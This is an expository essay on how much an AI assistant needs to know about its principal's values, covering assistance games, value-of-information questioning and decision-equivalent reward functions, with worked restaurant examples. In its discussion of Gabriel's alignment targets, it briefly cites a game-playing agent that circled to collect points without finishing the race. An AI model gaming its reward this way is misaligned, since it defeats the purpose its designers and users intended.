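# How much of a person's values an AI assistant must learn in order to help

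## What an assistant must know about the person it serves

An AI assistant is a program that acts on a person's behalf. It may answer a question, manage a calendar, write software or run a project that takes days. The best action at each step depends on both the facts about the world and the person's values, and the assistant knows those values only partly.

How much an assistant must know about a person's values depends on the task. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book dinner for four on Friday. The assistant can do this well if it knows her taste in food, her budget, and that one of the guests cannot stand noise. It doesn't need to know how she votes. Now suppose she asks it to rewrite her will. It would have to know things it might learn almost nothing about in ten years of booking her dinners flawlessly, such as how she weighs one child's needs against another's, what she thinks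 she owes a brother she no longer speaks to, and which causes she believes in strongly enough to leave them money.

Decision theory, which studies how to choose well under uncertainty, is relevant to the difference between these tasks. So is a newer line of AI research that treats helping someone as a game in which only one player knows the goal. Both rely on the same few terms.

### Rewards, options and regret

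The person an assistant acts for is its *principal*. The word comes from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose interests may differ. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an employee has desires of their own, but says a machine goes wrong only because it lacks information about what the principal wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists this lack of information as one cause of misalignment and a wrongly specified objective as another.

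Developers of commercial assistants have adopted the word "principal". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It counts both the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it as principals. Claude should weigh the interests of other people who appear in a conversation, but it does not act on their behalf. Most of the theory simplifies this to one assistant and one principal.

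A *reward function* is a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for the principal. Many models build it from *features*, which are measurable aspects of an outcome such as its cost or its noise level. The principal's values give each feature a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

reward = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

For the dinner, with invented scores from 0 to 10, the sum might look like this:

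| Feature | Weight | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Low price | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Money to political causes | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Reward (w · f) | | 6.1 | 6.7 |

The *option set* contains everything the assistant can do, which here is book A or book B. Restaurant B is better, so booking A incurs a *regret* of 0.6, the difference in value between the best available option and the chosen one. The unknown weight does not affect this comparison because it multiplies zero in both columns. In the will example, the options differ on the feature this weight applies to, so an assistant that does not know the weight cannot rank them.

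Most tasks involve more than one choice. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as trying B first, falling back on A, and phoning the principal if both are full. The *dynamics* describe how actions lead to new states of the world. A request that reaches B by noon may get a table nine times in ten, and one that arrives at six only half the time. When outcomes are uncertain, a natural way to compare options is by *expected value*, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. At six o'clock, if there is time for only one attempt and failure means no dinner, B has an expected value of 0.5 × 6.7 = 3.35. A certain table at A has a value of 6.1, so the assistant should now book A, even though the principal's values have not changed.

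Uncertainty about the values themselves enters the calculation in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The principal's relative liking for paperclips is a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips with q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. Ninety paperclips would then be worth either 18 or 72, which averages to 45, and the same holds for ninety staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make the mixture. If θ turns out to be 0.8, its regret is 72 − 50 = 22, even though it made the best choice given its information.

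### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from their behavior. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the assistant also served a goal it couldn't observe, but the person was treated as part of the environment. In an assistance game the person is a player, which gives them a reason to teach the assistant what the reward function is.

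The game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and a separate set for the assistant, A_R;
- the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and which only the person observes;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive;
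- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, known to both;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a value of θ. At each step both players see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. The dynamics then produce the next state. The person's policy can depend on θ. The assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, so whatever it learns about θ it must learn from there and from its starting beliefs. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

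R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts for 8.1.

An assistant can share a person's reward without taking on her appetites. Someone who walks to the kitchen every morning clearly wants coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that nobody wants a robot that wants coffee too. The robot's fixed objective is the person's reward, which here means that she gets coffee.

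A system that first learns a reward and then maximises it treats the person as an outside source of feedback and optimises its estimate of the reward as if it were correct. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant act in the same world, and the assistant's success depends on the true reward. The assistant therefore has reason to stay uncertain about the reward, keep learning about it while it works, and ask the person questions when the answers are worth the interruption.

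In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the parameter θ is the plan of a house rather than a list of weights. The assistant helps a player build the house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells that can each hold one of ten block types (counting air). Only the player can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns +1, and each wrong one earns −1. The game is meant to include kinds of help that require different amounts of knowledge. To dig out the foundation, the assistant only needs to see the player mark the outline, but to add the last decorations, it needs specific information about this particular house. The contrast between the dinner and the will therefore also occurs within a single task.

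*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends regret to a game that the person and the assistant play over many rounds, with a preference that may change from one round to the next. Its *assistance regret* is the gap between the reward the two players collect and the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have collected on the same preferences. Because the benchmark covers both players, the regret grows when the person signals badly as well as when the assistant guesses badly. The definition also allows a lower benchmark. The paper's algorithms are measured against a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total reward, because the paper proves that doing better is computationally intractable under a standard assumption.

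All of these versions assume that the person already knows θ when they act, but people often find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, while an assistant helps. In simulations, the help lowered regret for most of the learning strategies tested. An assistant that wrongly assumed the person already knew their preferences could do worse than no assistant.

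### Intent alignment and value alignment

The formal game does not specify what an assistant should be built to aim at. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered one answer in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he said that a system has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its user wants. An assistant can meet this definition and still make mistakes, such as booking a steakhouse because it wrongly believes its user likes steak. Learning more about her would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

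*Value alignment* has a less settled meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research literature, found broad agreement that AI systems should act in line with people and their values, but definitions otherwise varied and were often shallow, and some papers gave none. For a single principal, a fairly strict definition is useful. A value-aligned assistant is built around a model of what its principal values, and it uses that model to make choices whether or not she has asked for anything. If she told it to book an expensive restaurant, it might weigh the bill against her hope of retiring early, while an intent-aligned assistant would be more likely to ask which evening suits her.

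Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. It could follow a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, or their interests. The sixth target is values, by which he means what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Instructions alone are a poor target. For example, researchers trained an AI agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

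Gabriel argues that following a person's intentions may itself require a robust grasp of their preferences and values. The meaning of a request often depends on things the person leaves unsaid, and some requests refer to values directly, such as "do what is best for everyone." A very fast system may also face choices about which nobody has yet formed an intention. Intent alignment therefore doesn't limit how much an assistant may need to know. When the woman asks for a new will, she is only asking her assistant to do what she wants, but it may need to know a lot about her values to do that.

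Anthropic's document shows how much an assistant may need to understand to help with even a small request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, and they illustrate most of these with software examples. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. The person would not want the code rewritten in another programming language, though they might never think to say so. If they prefer a fix that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should respect their decision. Claude needs to know a good deal about the person to do all this, but nearly all of it concerns the task.

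According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function can represent any of Gabriel's targets, though some only awkwardly. Norms are a hard case because the right act may depend on the past as well as the present. For example, whether the principal should pay a neighbour fifty pounds depends on whether she promised to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper objection that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but a poor final target. If that is right, the weights in the dinner table summarise the reasons for her choices, and they may mislead an assistant once those reasons change. The formalism can still be useful, but the objection is a reason not to read too much into weights that an assistant has fitted to a handful of past choices.

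### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum in how much of a person's values an assistant sets out to learn. In *narrow value learning*, the system learns the person's subgoals and instrumental values, which are things they want as means to something else. For example, it learns that they are trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating new ones. In *ambitious value learning*, it learns their preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow.

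In *What is narrow value learning?*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah counts learning as narrow if it produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. Domains can be wider or narrower, so narrowness is a matter of degree. Learning which food someone likes is near the narrow end, while learning their life goals and how to help achieve them is much closer to the broad end. Researchers dispute whether narrow learning can be enough for a highly capable assistant.

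The distinction between narrow and ambitious learning does not match the one between intent and value alignment. An intent-aligned assistant usually needs only narrow learning, but the will would require something much closer to ambitious learning.

### How much is enough

An assistant can sometimes make the best choice without knowing its principal's values exactly. The office-supplies robot, for example, needs to know only which of three ranges θ falls in. Ninety paperclips are best if θ is above 5/9, ninety staples if it is below 4/9, and fifty of each if it is in between.

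An assistant may need to know more about a person's values as its options grow. If the robot could make many different mixtures of paperclips and staples, it might have to know θ, the person's preference between the two, much more precisely. If it could also spend the office budget, hire staff or move the business to another city, knowing θ would no longer be enough. Those choices would also affect colleagues, savings and family life, and the robot couldn't infer what the person wants for these from a preference for paperclips.

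## The value of learning a preference before acting

An assistant that is unsure what its principal wants can act on its best guess or find out more first. Questions take up the principal's time and attention. The assistant can use decision theory to calculate the value of an answer and compare it with that burden. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) are the classic sources for the method.

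### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant has to book either a Thai or an Italian restaurant for its principal and assigns a probability of 0.6 to her liking spicy food.

| | Likes spice (0.6) | Does not (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Italian | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |

If the assistant has to act now, it should book the Italian restaurant, which is worth 7. If it can first ask whether she likes spice, it will book Thai when she does and Italian when she doesn't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8 on average. Her answer is therefore worth 1.8. This is also the expected regret of booking Italian without asking, since there is a 0.6 probability that Thai would have been worth 3 more.

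To write this in general form, let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to each possible set of values θ, and let U(a, θ) be the reward of option a under those values. The value of acting now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(a, θ)

The *expected value of perfect information* is what the assistant would gain by learning θ exactly:

EVPI = Σ b(θ) [max over a of U(a, θ)] − V(b)

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. With perfect information, the assistant picks the best option for each θ, and the values of those choices are then averaged over θ. Without it, the assistant has to average each option's value over θ first and then pick a single option to use for all θ.

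Most questions reveal less than this. If question q has possible answers y, and b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing y, then the *expected value of information* of the question is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

Suppose the assistant can only ask whether she enjoyed a curry last month. People who like spice say yes 80 per cent of the time, and people who don't say yes 20 per cent of the time. A yes raises the probability that she likes spice to 0.86, which makes the Thai restaurant worth 8.86. A no lowers it to 0.27, and Italian stays the better choice at 7. She will say yes with probability 0.56, so by asking, the assistant can expect 0.56 × 8.86 + 0.44 × 7 = 8.04, which is 1.04 more than it can expect without asking. If the question inconveniences her by c on the same scale, the assistant should ask only when c is less than 1.04.

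A free answer about a person's preferences never has negative expected value if the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and keeps the same options, because it can still do what it would have done without the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and add that an assistant gains nothing from an answer if it would act the same way whatever it heard.

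These formulas measure the gain in units of reward. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts this measure with the highest price a person should pay for the information. It advises against using the gain in expected utility to compare information across decisions when the person's attitude to risk matters.

### Information that changes nothing

The number of *bits* in an answer measures how much uncertainty it removes. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both replies are equally likely. In general, the average information in an answer is its *entropy*:

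H = −Σ p log₂ p

When the assistant is booking dinner, learning whether the principal likes spice gives it 0.97 bits of information and is worth 1.8. Learning which of two equally likely parties she voted for gives it a full bit but is worth nothing for this task.

Even a question that tells the assistant more about whether she likes spice can be worthless. The Thai restaurant is the better choice only if the probability that she likes spice is above 0.625. Suppose the assistant asks whether she likes ginger, and her answer will move this probability from 0.6 to either 0.62 or 0.58. Both are below 0.625, so the assistant will book the Italian restaurant whatever she answers.

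The number of bits also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every reward in the table were a thousand times larger, the answer about spice would still carry 0.97 bits but would be worth 1,800. Changing the restaurants on the list could also raise or lower the value of the same answer.

There is a limit on how much information about someone's values a single choice can require. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, study an agent that has to find the best action in an unknown environment. The same mathematics applies when the unknown is a person's values θ. Let A* be the best option under those values, and let I(A*; θ) be the information about θ that identifying A* requires. If there are N options, then

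I(A*; θ) ≤ H(A*) ≤ log₂ N

The first step holds because A* can't carry more information about θ than it contains in total. The second holds because the entropy of a choice among N options is highest when all are equally likely. Choosing between two restaurants therefore requires at most one bit, choosing among 1,024 at most ten, and choosing among a million at most about twenty. This limit doesn't depend on how many numbers a full description of the person's values would take.

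In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, an assistant needs far less information to choose its next move than to identify the whole plan. Singling out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely plans would take about 1,329 bits, while choosing which of ten block types to put in which of 1,100 cells takes at most 14. The 14-bit bound counts only the information in the final choice, and a person who hasn't seen the list of options may need to say far more to convey it.

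### Settling for a good option

An assistant needs even less information if its principal will accept a choice that is slightly worse than the best. *Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. Arumugam and Van Roy apply it to decisions, building on earlier work by Russo and Van Roy. If the loss is the expected regret, the smallest amount of information that keeps it at or below D is

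R(D) = min I(A; θ), over all ways of choosing A with expected regret ≤ D

R(D) never rises as D grows, so accepting a larger loss never requires more information. In the dinner example, the assistant needs 0.97 bits to always make the best choice. To keep the average regret to 0.5, it needs only about 0.42 bits, which it could get from a hint with a suitable error rate. If an average regret of 1.8 is acceptable, the assistant needs no information and can just book Italian.

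Arumugam and Van Roy use this trade-off to let an agent decide for itself what to learn. The designer sets one number, which says how heavily to penalise a loss compared with a bit of information, and the agent recalculates its target as its beliefs change. (Their version penalises the square of the shortfall in reward.) *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound on the regret of this method over T rounds with |A| actions and rewards between 0 and 1:

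expected regret ≤ √(2|A| R(D) T) + 2T√D

The first term is the regret from learning, and it shrinks as the agent settles for a worse action. The second is the regret from settling. At D = 0 the second term is zero and the agent has to identify the best action. At D = 1 any action will do, so the agent needs no information, but the bound is useless because it allows more regret than is possible.

Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, with three options whose estimated average rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The estimates are uncertain, so any of the three might be the best. When the penalty for using information is small, the simulated agent tries all three. As the penalty rises to moderate levels, the agent stops choosing the option with the lowest estimate, then the middle one, until it always chooses the one with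 the highest. As the penalty rises further, its choices depend less and less on its estimates, until it picks at random.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant can use the same formulas to choose between questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) did this for prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended strongly on how the woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, although doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

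The program started with probabilities based on other women's values and then repeated four steps:

1. Find the best plan given the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, by following this plan instead of the one that is best for her.
3. Stop and recommend the plan if that loss is below a set threshold.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest expected value of information and update the probabilities.

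The loss in the second step is the expected value of perfect information about her values, so the program stops asking questions when knowing her values completely would add little. Each question was whether she would prefer a particular outcome for sure or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded preferences of 51 women, using a model with 108 outcomes. At the looser of two thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the stricter threshold, the averages were 5.9 to 9.0 questions and a loss of 0.001 to 0.015. Some cases were much worse than average, and one recommendation at the looser threshold lost 0.28.

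Many assistants show people a short list and ask them to pick. The list has to contain something the person will like, and the assistant also learns about their preferences from what they choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the best list to recommend is also the best list to ask about, even though the two aims seem to conflict.

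To see why, take any list used as a question and replace each item with what the assistant would recommend if the person picked it. A person choosing directly from this new list does at least as well as one who answers the question and accepts the recommendation, so the best list to recommend is at least as good as any question. That list is equally good as a question, because the assistant can recommend whatever the person picks. In the dinner example, "Thai or Italian?" is worth 8.8 as a question or as a recommendation. Their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), also covers people who sometimes pick the wrong item. It points out that the items with the highest individual scores don't usually make the best list, since they may all suit the same kind of person.

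### Choosing without probabilities

These calculations need a *prior*, meaning the probabilities the assistant starts with, and it may have no good basis for one. It can instead list the values its principal might have and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. For a set W of possible values, the *minimax regret* is

MMR(W) = min over a of max over θ in W of [best available reward under θ − U(a, θ)]

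Booking the Thai restaurant could cause a regret of 5 (if she dislikes spice), and booking the Italian one a regret of 3 (if she likes it). An assistant that minimizes its maximum regret would therefore book Italian. It would do so even with strong evidence that she likes spice, as long as it hadn't ruled out that she dislikes it. If the probability that she likes spice is 0.95, Thai has an expected value of 9.6, so ignoring the evidence would be a serious mistake. Using a prior avoids this mistake, but a badly wrong prior can cause others.

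Under this rule, an assistant would naturally ask the question whose least helpful answer leaves the lowest minimax regret. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, found that this method can stall. For every available question, one answer may leave the worst case unchanged, so the assistant stops asking even though the other answer would help a great deal. In their experiments, a rule that weighted each answer's improvement by its probability did considerably better, so some use of probability helped even in a method designed to work without a prior.

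### Questions that are valuable only together

All of these methods calculate the value of one question at a time, as if the assistant had to act straight after the answer. They can therefore assign no value to questions that are useful together. The ginger question is worth nothing because a yes raises the probability that the principal likes spice only to 0.62. Suppose a question about mustard is equally informative and gives a separate clue. If she says yes to both, the probability rises to 0.64 and the Thai restaurant is worth 7.12. The pair of questions is worth about 0.03, although each alone is worth zero.

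The loss can be much larger. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a case with six outcomes that can be pictured in a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she loves. The assistant can choose an even gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

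Before any questions, each gamble is worth 0.35 and the safe outcome is worth 0.75, so the safe outcome is best. If the assistant asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. If she dislikes that outcome, the best gamble is worth only 0.5. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will therefore never ask. But if her answers are accurate, two or three well-chosen questions always identify the pair, and the right gamble is then worth 0.95. Boutilier subtracted 0.02 for each question, so the assistant would lose at most 0.06 to gain 0.20.

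To find such sequences, Boutilier treats the whole conversation as one planning problem, in which the assistant chooses at each step between asking another question and making the final decision. This takes so much computing that even an example with four outcomes needed more than three hours of preparation on a computer of the time. The program then chose its questions in a few hundredths of a second, but its estimates were rough, so it sometimes asked nonsensical questions or got stuck in loops.

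### Language models that decide when to ask

Language models can estimate the probabilities used in these calculations. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how likely each possible goal was, predict the user's answer to each candidate question, and ask only if the expected gain outweighed the burden of asking. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

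One set of tests mixed the animal and medical tasks. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, while a question cost the same in both. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash after subtracting the cost of its questions:

| Cost per question | Asking by value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
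| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method did well when the penalty for each question was small, but at the largest penalty it did worse than an assistant that never asked. With accurate estimates it should have stopped asking, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. The method still responded to the stakes. In one comparison, it kept questioning a patient for several rounds after an assistant that relied on a confidence threshold had stopped.

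Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the value of information with the amount of information by building two versions of an assistant for answering ambiguous questions. One asked the user a question when the answer was likely to improve its response, and the other asked when the answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the user meant. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the first version reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions per conversation. The second asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54, so the main benefit of the first was that it asked fewer questions. Another method, which drafted twenty responses and took a vote on whether to ask, scored 0.56 but needed more computation.

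The benefit was larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did about six percentage points worse. Language models played the users in both tasks, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the questions. The assistant also looked only one question ahead, which makes it susceptible to the problem Boutilier described.

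In a variant of the question-answering task, users could correct a bad answer instead of having to accept it. The assistant then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Likewise, if the principal can change the dinner booking for free and with no effort, the assistant can book Italian and let her switch to Thai. This plan is worth 8.8 and requires no question. If the restaurant keeps a large deposit, it is better to ask first.

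## Which differences in values leave the best choice unchanged

Two people can have different values and still want the same restaurant booked. Suppose we add a third restaurant, C, to the two from the first dinner example. C is cheap and fairly quiet, but its food is poor. Ana weights food, quiet and low price at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while Ben weights them at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2.

| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B | Restaurant C |
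|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Quiet | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Low price | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Reward for Ana | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Reward for Ben | 5.35 | 7.15 | 5.8 |

An assistant should book B for either of them, so for this task it doesn't need to know how their values differ. Two reward functions are *decision-equivalent* for a task if they make the same options best. If Best(θ) is the set of options with the highest reward under values θ, then θ and θ′ are decision-equivalent when

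Best(θ) = Best(θ′)

This sorts all possible values into classes. A fact about the principal is decision-relevant if it helps tell the classes apart. A partial value model is decision-sufficient if it identifies the best option as well as the full reward function would. For the office-supplies robot, the classes are the three ranges of θ and the two points between them, at each of which two plans tie.

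Being *decision-equivalent* is a weaker condition than agreeing about everything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares reward functions that have the same best policies with reward functions that put all policies in the same order. Reward functions that put all policies in the same order must have the same best policies, but those with the same best policies can order the rest differently. Ana and Ben, for example, both prefer B but disagree about the rest. Their disagreement matters if B is full, because the assistant should then book A for Ana and C for Ben.

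How similar two reward functions must be depends on what they are for. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), which simplifies reward functions so that people can read them, allows more changes when a reward function will serve only one task, and very few when it must serve every task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never affects behaviour. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the multiplication does matter, because each task adds a known reward to the person's unknown one. For example, doubling all of Ana's weights won't change which restaurant she prefers, but it may change whether a better dinner is worth a fixed taxi fare.

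### What a player needs to know about a partner

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, worked out the same idea for cooperating players who don't know their partner's policy. A driver, for example, needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going.

The main tool is the *best-response map*, which takes a partner's policy to the set of policies that do best alongside it. A set of partner policies is *strategically unambiguous* if every policy in it has the same best responses. A player who has narrowed the partner down to such a set knows enough to play optimally. The set contains no irrelevant information if adding any other policy would make the best response uncertain.

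Lauffer and colleagues proved that these largest sets are the *preimages* of the best-response map. Each preimage contains every partner policy with the same set of best responses. Adding a policy from outside the preimage would create ambiguity, because that policy has different best responses. An unambiguous set that omits part of the preimage can be enlarged without creating ambiguity. The preimages divide the partner's policies into the fewest groups that still determine the player's best responses. Two policies in the same group are *strategically equivalent*.

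Their example is a game in which both players receive the same payoff. Player X picks a row and player Y picks a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Y plays Middle with probability p and otherwise plays Left or Right. Player X then earns 1 − p on average from Top and p from Bottom, however Y divides the remaining probability between Left and Right. X should choose Top if p is below one half and Bottom if it is above, and can choose either if p is exactly one half. Y's possible policies form a two-dimensional space, but X only needs to know which of these three classes Y's policy falls into.

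The proof does not rely on any property specific to policies, so it also works if we replace the partner's policy with a principal's values and the responses with the assistant's options. It then shows that decision equivalence gives the coarsest sufficient division of the principal's possible values.

Lauffer and colleagues also computed the classes for small versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare food together. In one kitchen, an onion had to go into the pot exactly one step after a tomato. When the cooks could see each other, there were two classes, which differed in who fetched the tomato. When the pot blocked their view, there were six, because the cooks also had to agree in advance which of three moments to use. In a third kitchen, where the cooks had to walk around a central island without colliding, there was only one class, so each cook could watch the other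 and adjust without knowing anything about them beforehand. This last result applies only to partners who play optimally from any point in the game, which is probably too much to assume of people.

### Knowing what to do and knowing how good it will be

Player X can know the right move without knowing what it will earn. If Y never plays Middle, Top earns 1. If Y plays Middle 40 per cent of the time, Top is still the best response but earns only 0.6.

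Lauffer and colleagues define a stricter relation, *valued* strategic equivalence, for players who want to know both how best to respond and what reward to expect. Two partner policies are equivalent in this sense if they have the same best responses and those responses earn the same reward. In the game above, this relation splits the three classes into infinitely many, one for each value of p.

An assistant can be in the same position. Suppose Cleo gives food, quiet and low price the weights 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2. Restaurant B is worth 0.6 more to her than A, as it is to Ana, and it is the best of the three for both. Dinner there is worth 6.7 to Ana but only 5.35 to Cleo. If the assistant has already agreed to book a restaurant, it can ignore this difference. But if each of them could also stay at home for an evening worth 6, the difference matters, because Ana should go out and Cleo should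 stay at home.

### Optimality cones

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the classes have a simple geometric shape. Write the weights on food, quiet and low price as w₁, w₂ and w₃. Restaurant B is best whenever

−2w₁ + 6w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0  (B is at least as good as A)

3w₁ + 2w₂ − 3w₃ ≥ 0  (B is at least as good as C)

The numbers in each line are the differences between the restaurants' scores. Each inequality holds on one side of a plane through the space of weights. The weights that satisfy every inequality form B's *optimality cone*, the set of all weights for which B is a best choice. It is a cone because doubling every weight doubles every reward and leaves each comparison unchanged. Together, the three restaurants' cones fill the space, and two restaurants tie wherever their cones meet.

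The weights that make a given policy best also form a region of this kind. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates a result by Ng and Russell from 2000, which replaces the fixed scores with the expected total of each feature over time, with later amounts discounted. Each situation and alternative action gives one inequality, which requires the policy's action to lead to totals at least as good as the alternative's. A long task can have enormously many of these inequalities, but each still cuts the space of weights with a flat plane.

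A robot can behave well without having the same weights as the human, as long as its weights lie inside a region bounded by planes. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) calls this region the *aligned reward polytope* and uses it to test a robot. The test assumes that the robot acts rationally on its weights and uses the same features as the human.

### The decision-relevant subspace

An assistant that knows which cone its principal's weights lie in knows what to choose. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, worked out exactly which measurements can tell it. They describe the problem as minimising an unknown cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the sign reversed. It has three parts:

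- an option set X, which contains all plans that satisfy some linear constraints, such as a budget;
- a set W of weight vectors that the principal might have, given what the assistant already knows;
- a list of measurements q₁, …, q_k, chosen in advance, each of which reveals the exact value of w · q.

The measurement (0, 1, 0) gives the weight on quiet, and (−2, 6, −1) gives how much better B is than A. A list of measurements is *sufficient* if any two weight vectors in W that give the same results also make the same options best.

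Call an option *reachable* if it is best for at least one weight vector in W. The directions that matter are the differences between reachable options, along with everything that can be built by scaling and adding those differences:

S = span{x − x′ : x and x′ are reachable}

Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, call S the *decision-relevant subspace* and write d* for its number of dimensions. The theorem of Bennouna and colleagues is that, when W is open and convex, the measurements are sufficient if and only if

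S ⊆ span{q₁, …, q_k}

W is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. It is open if any small enough change to a member's weights gives another member of W, so no weight is fixed at an exact value. When W is both convex and open, the smallest sufficient list has d* measurements, however many features there are.

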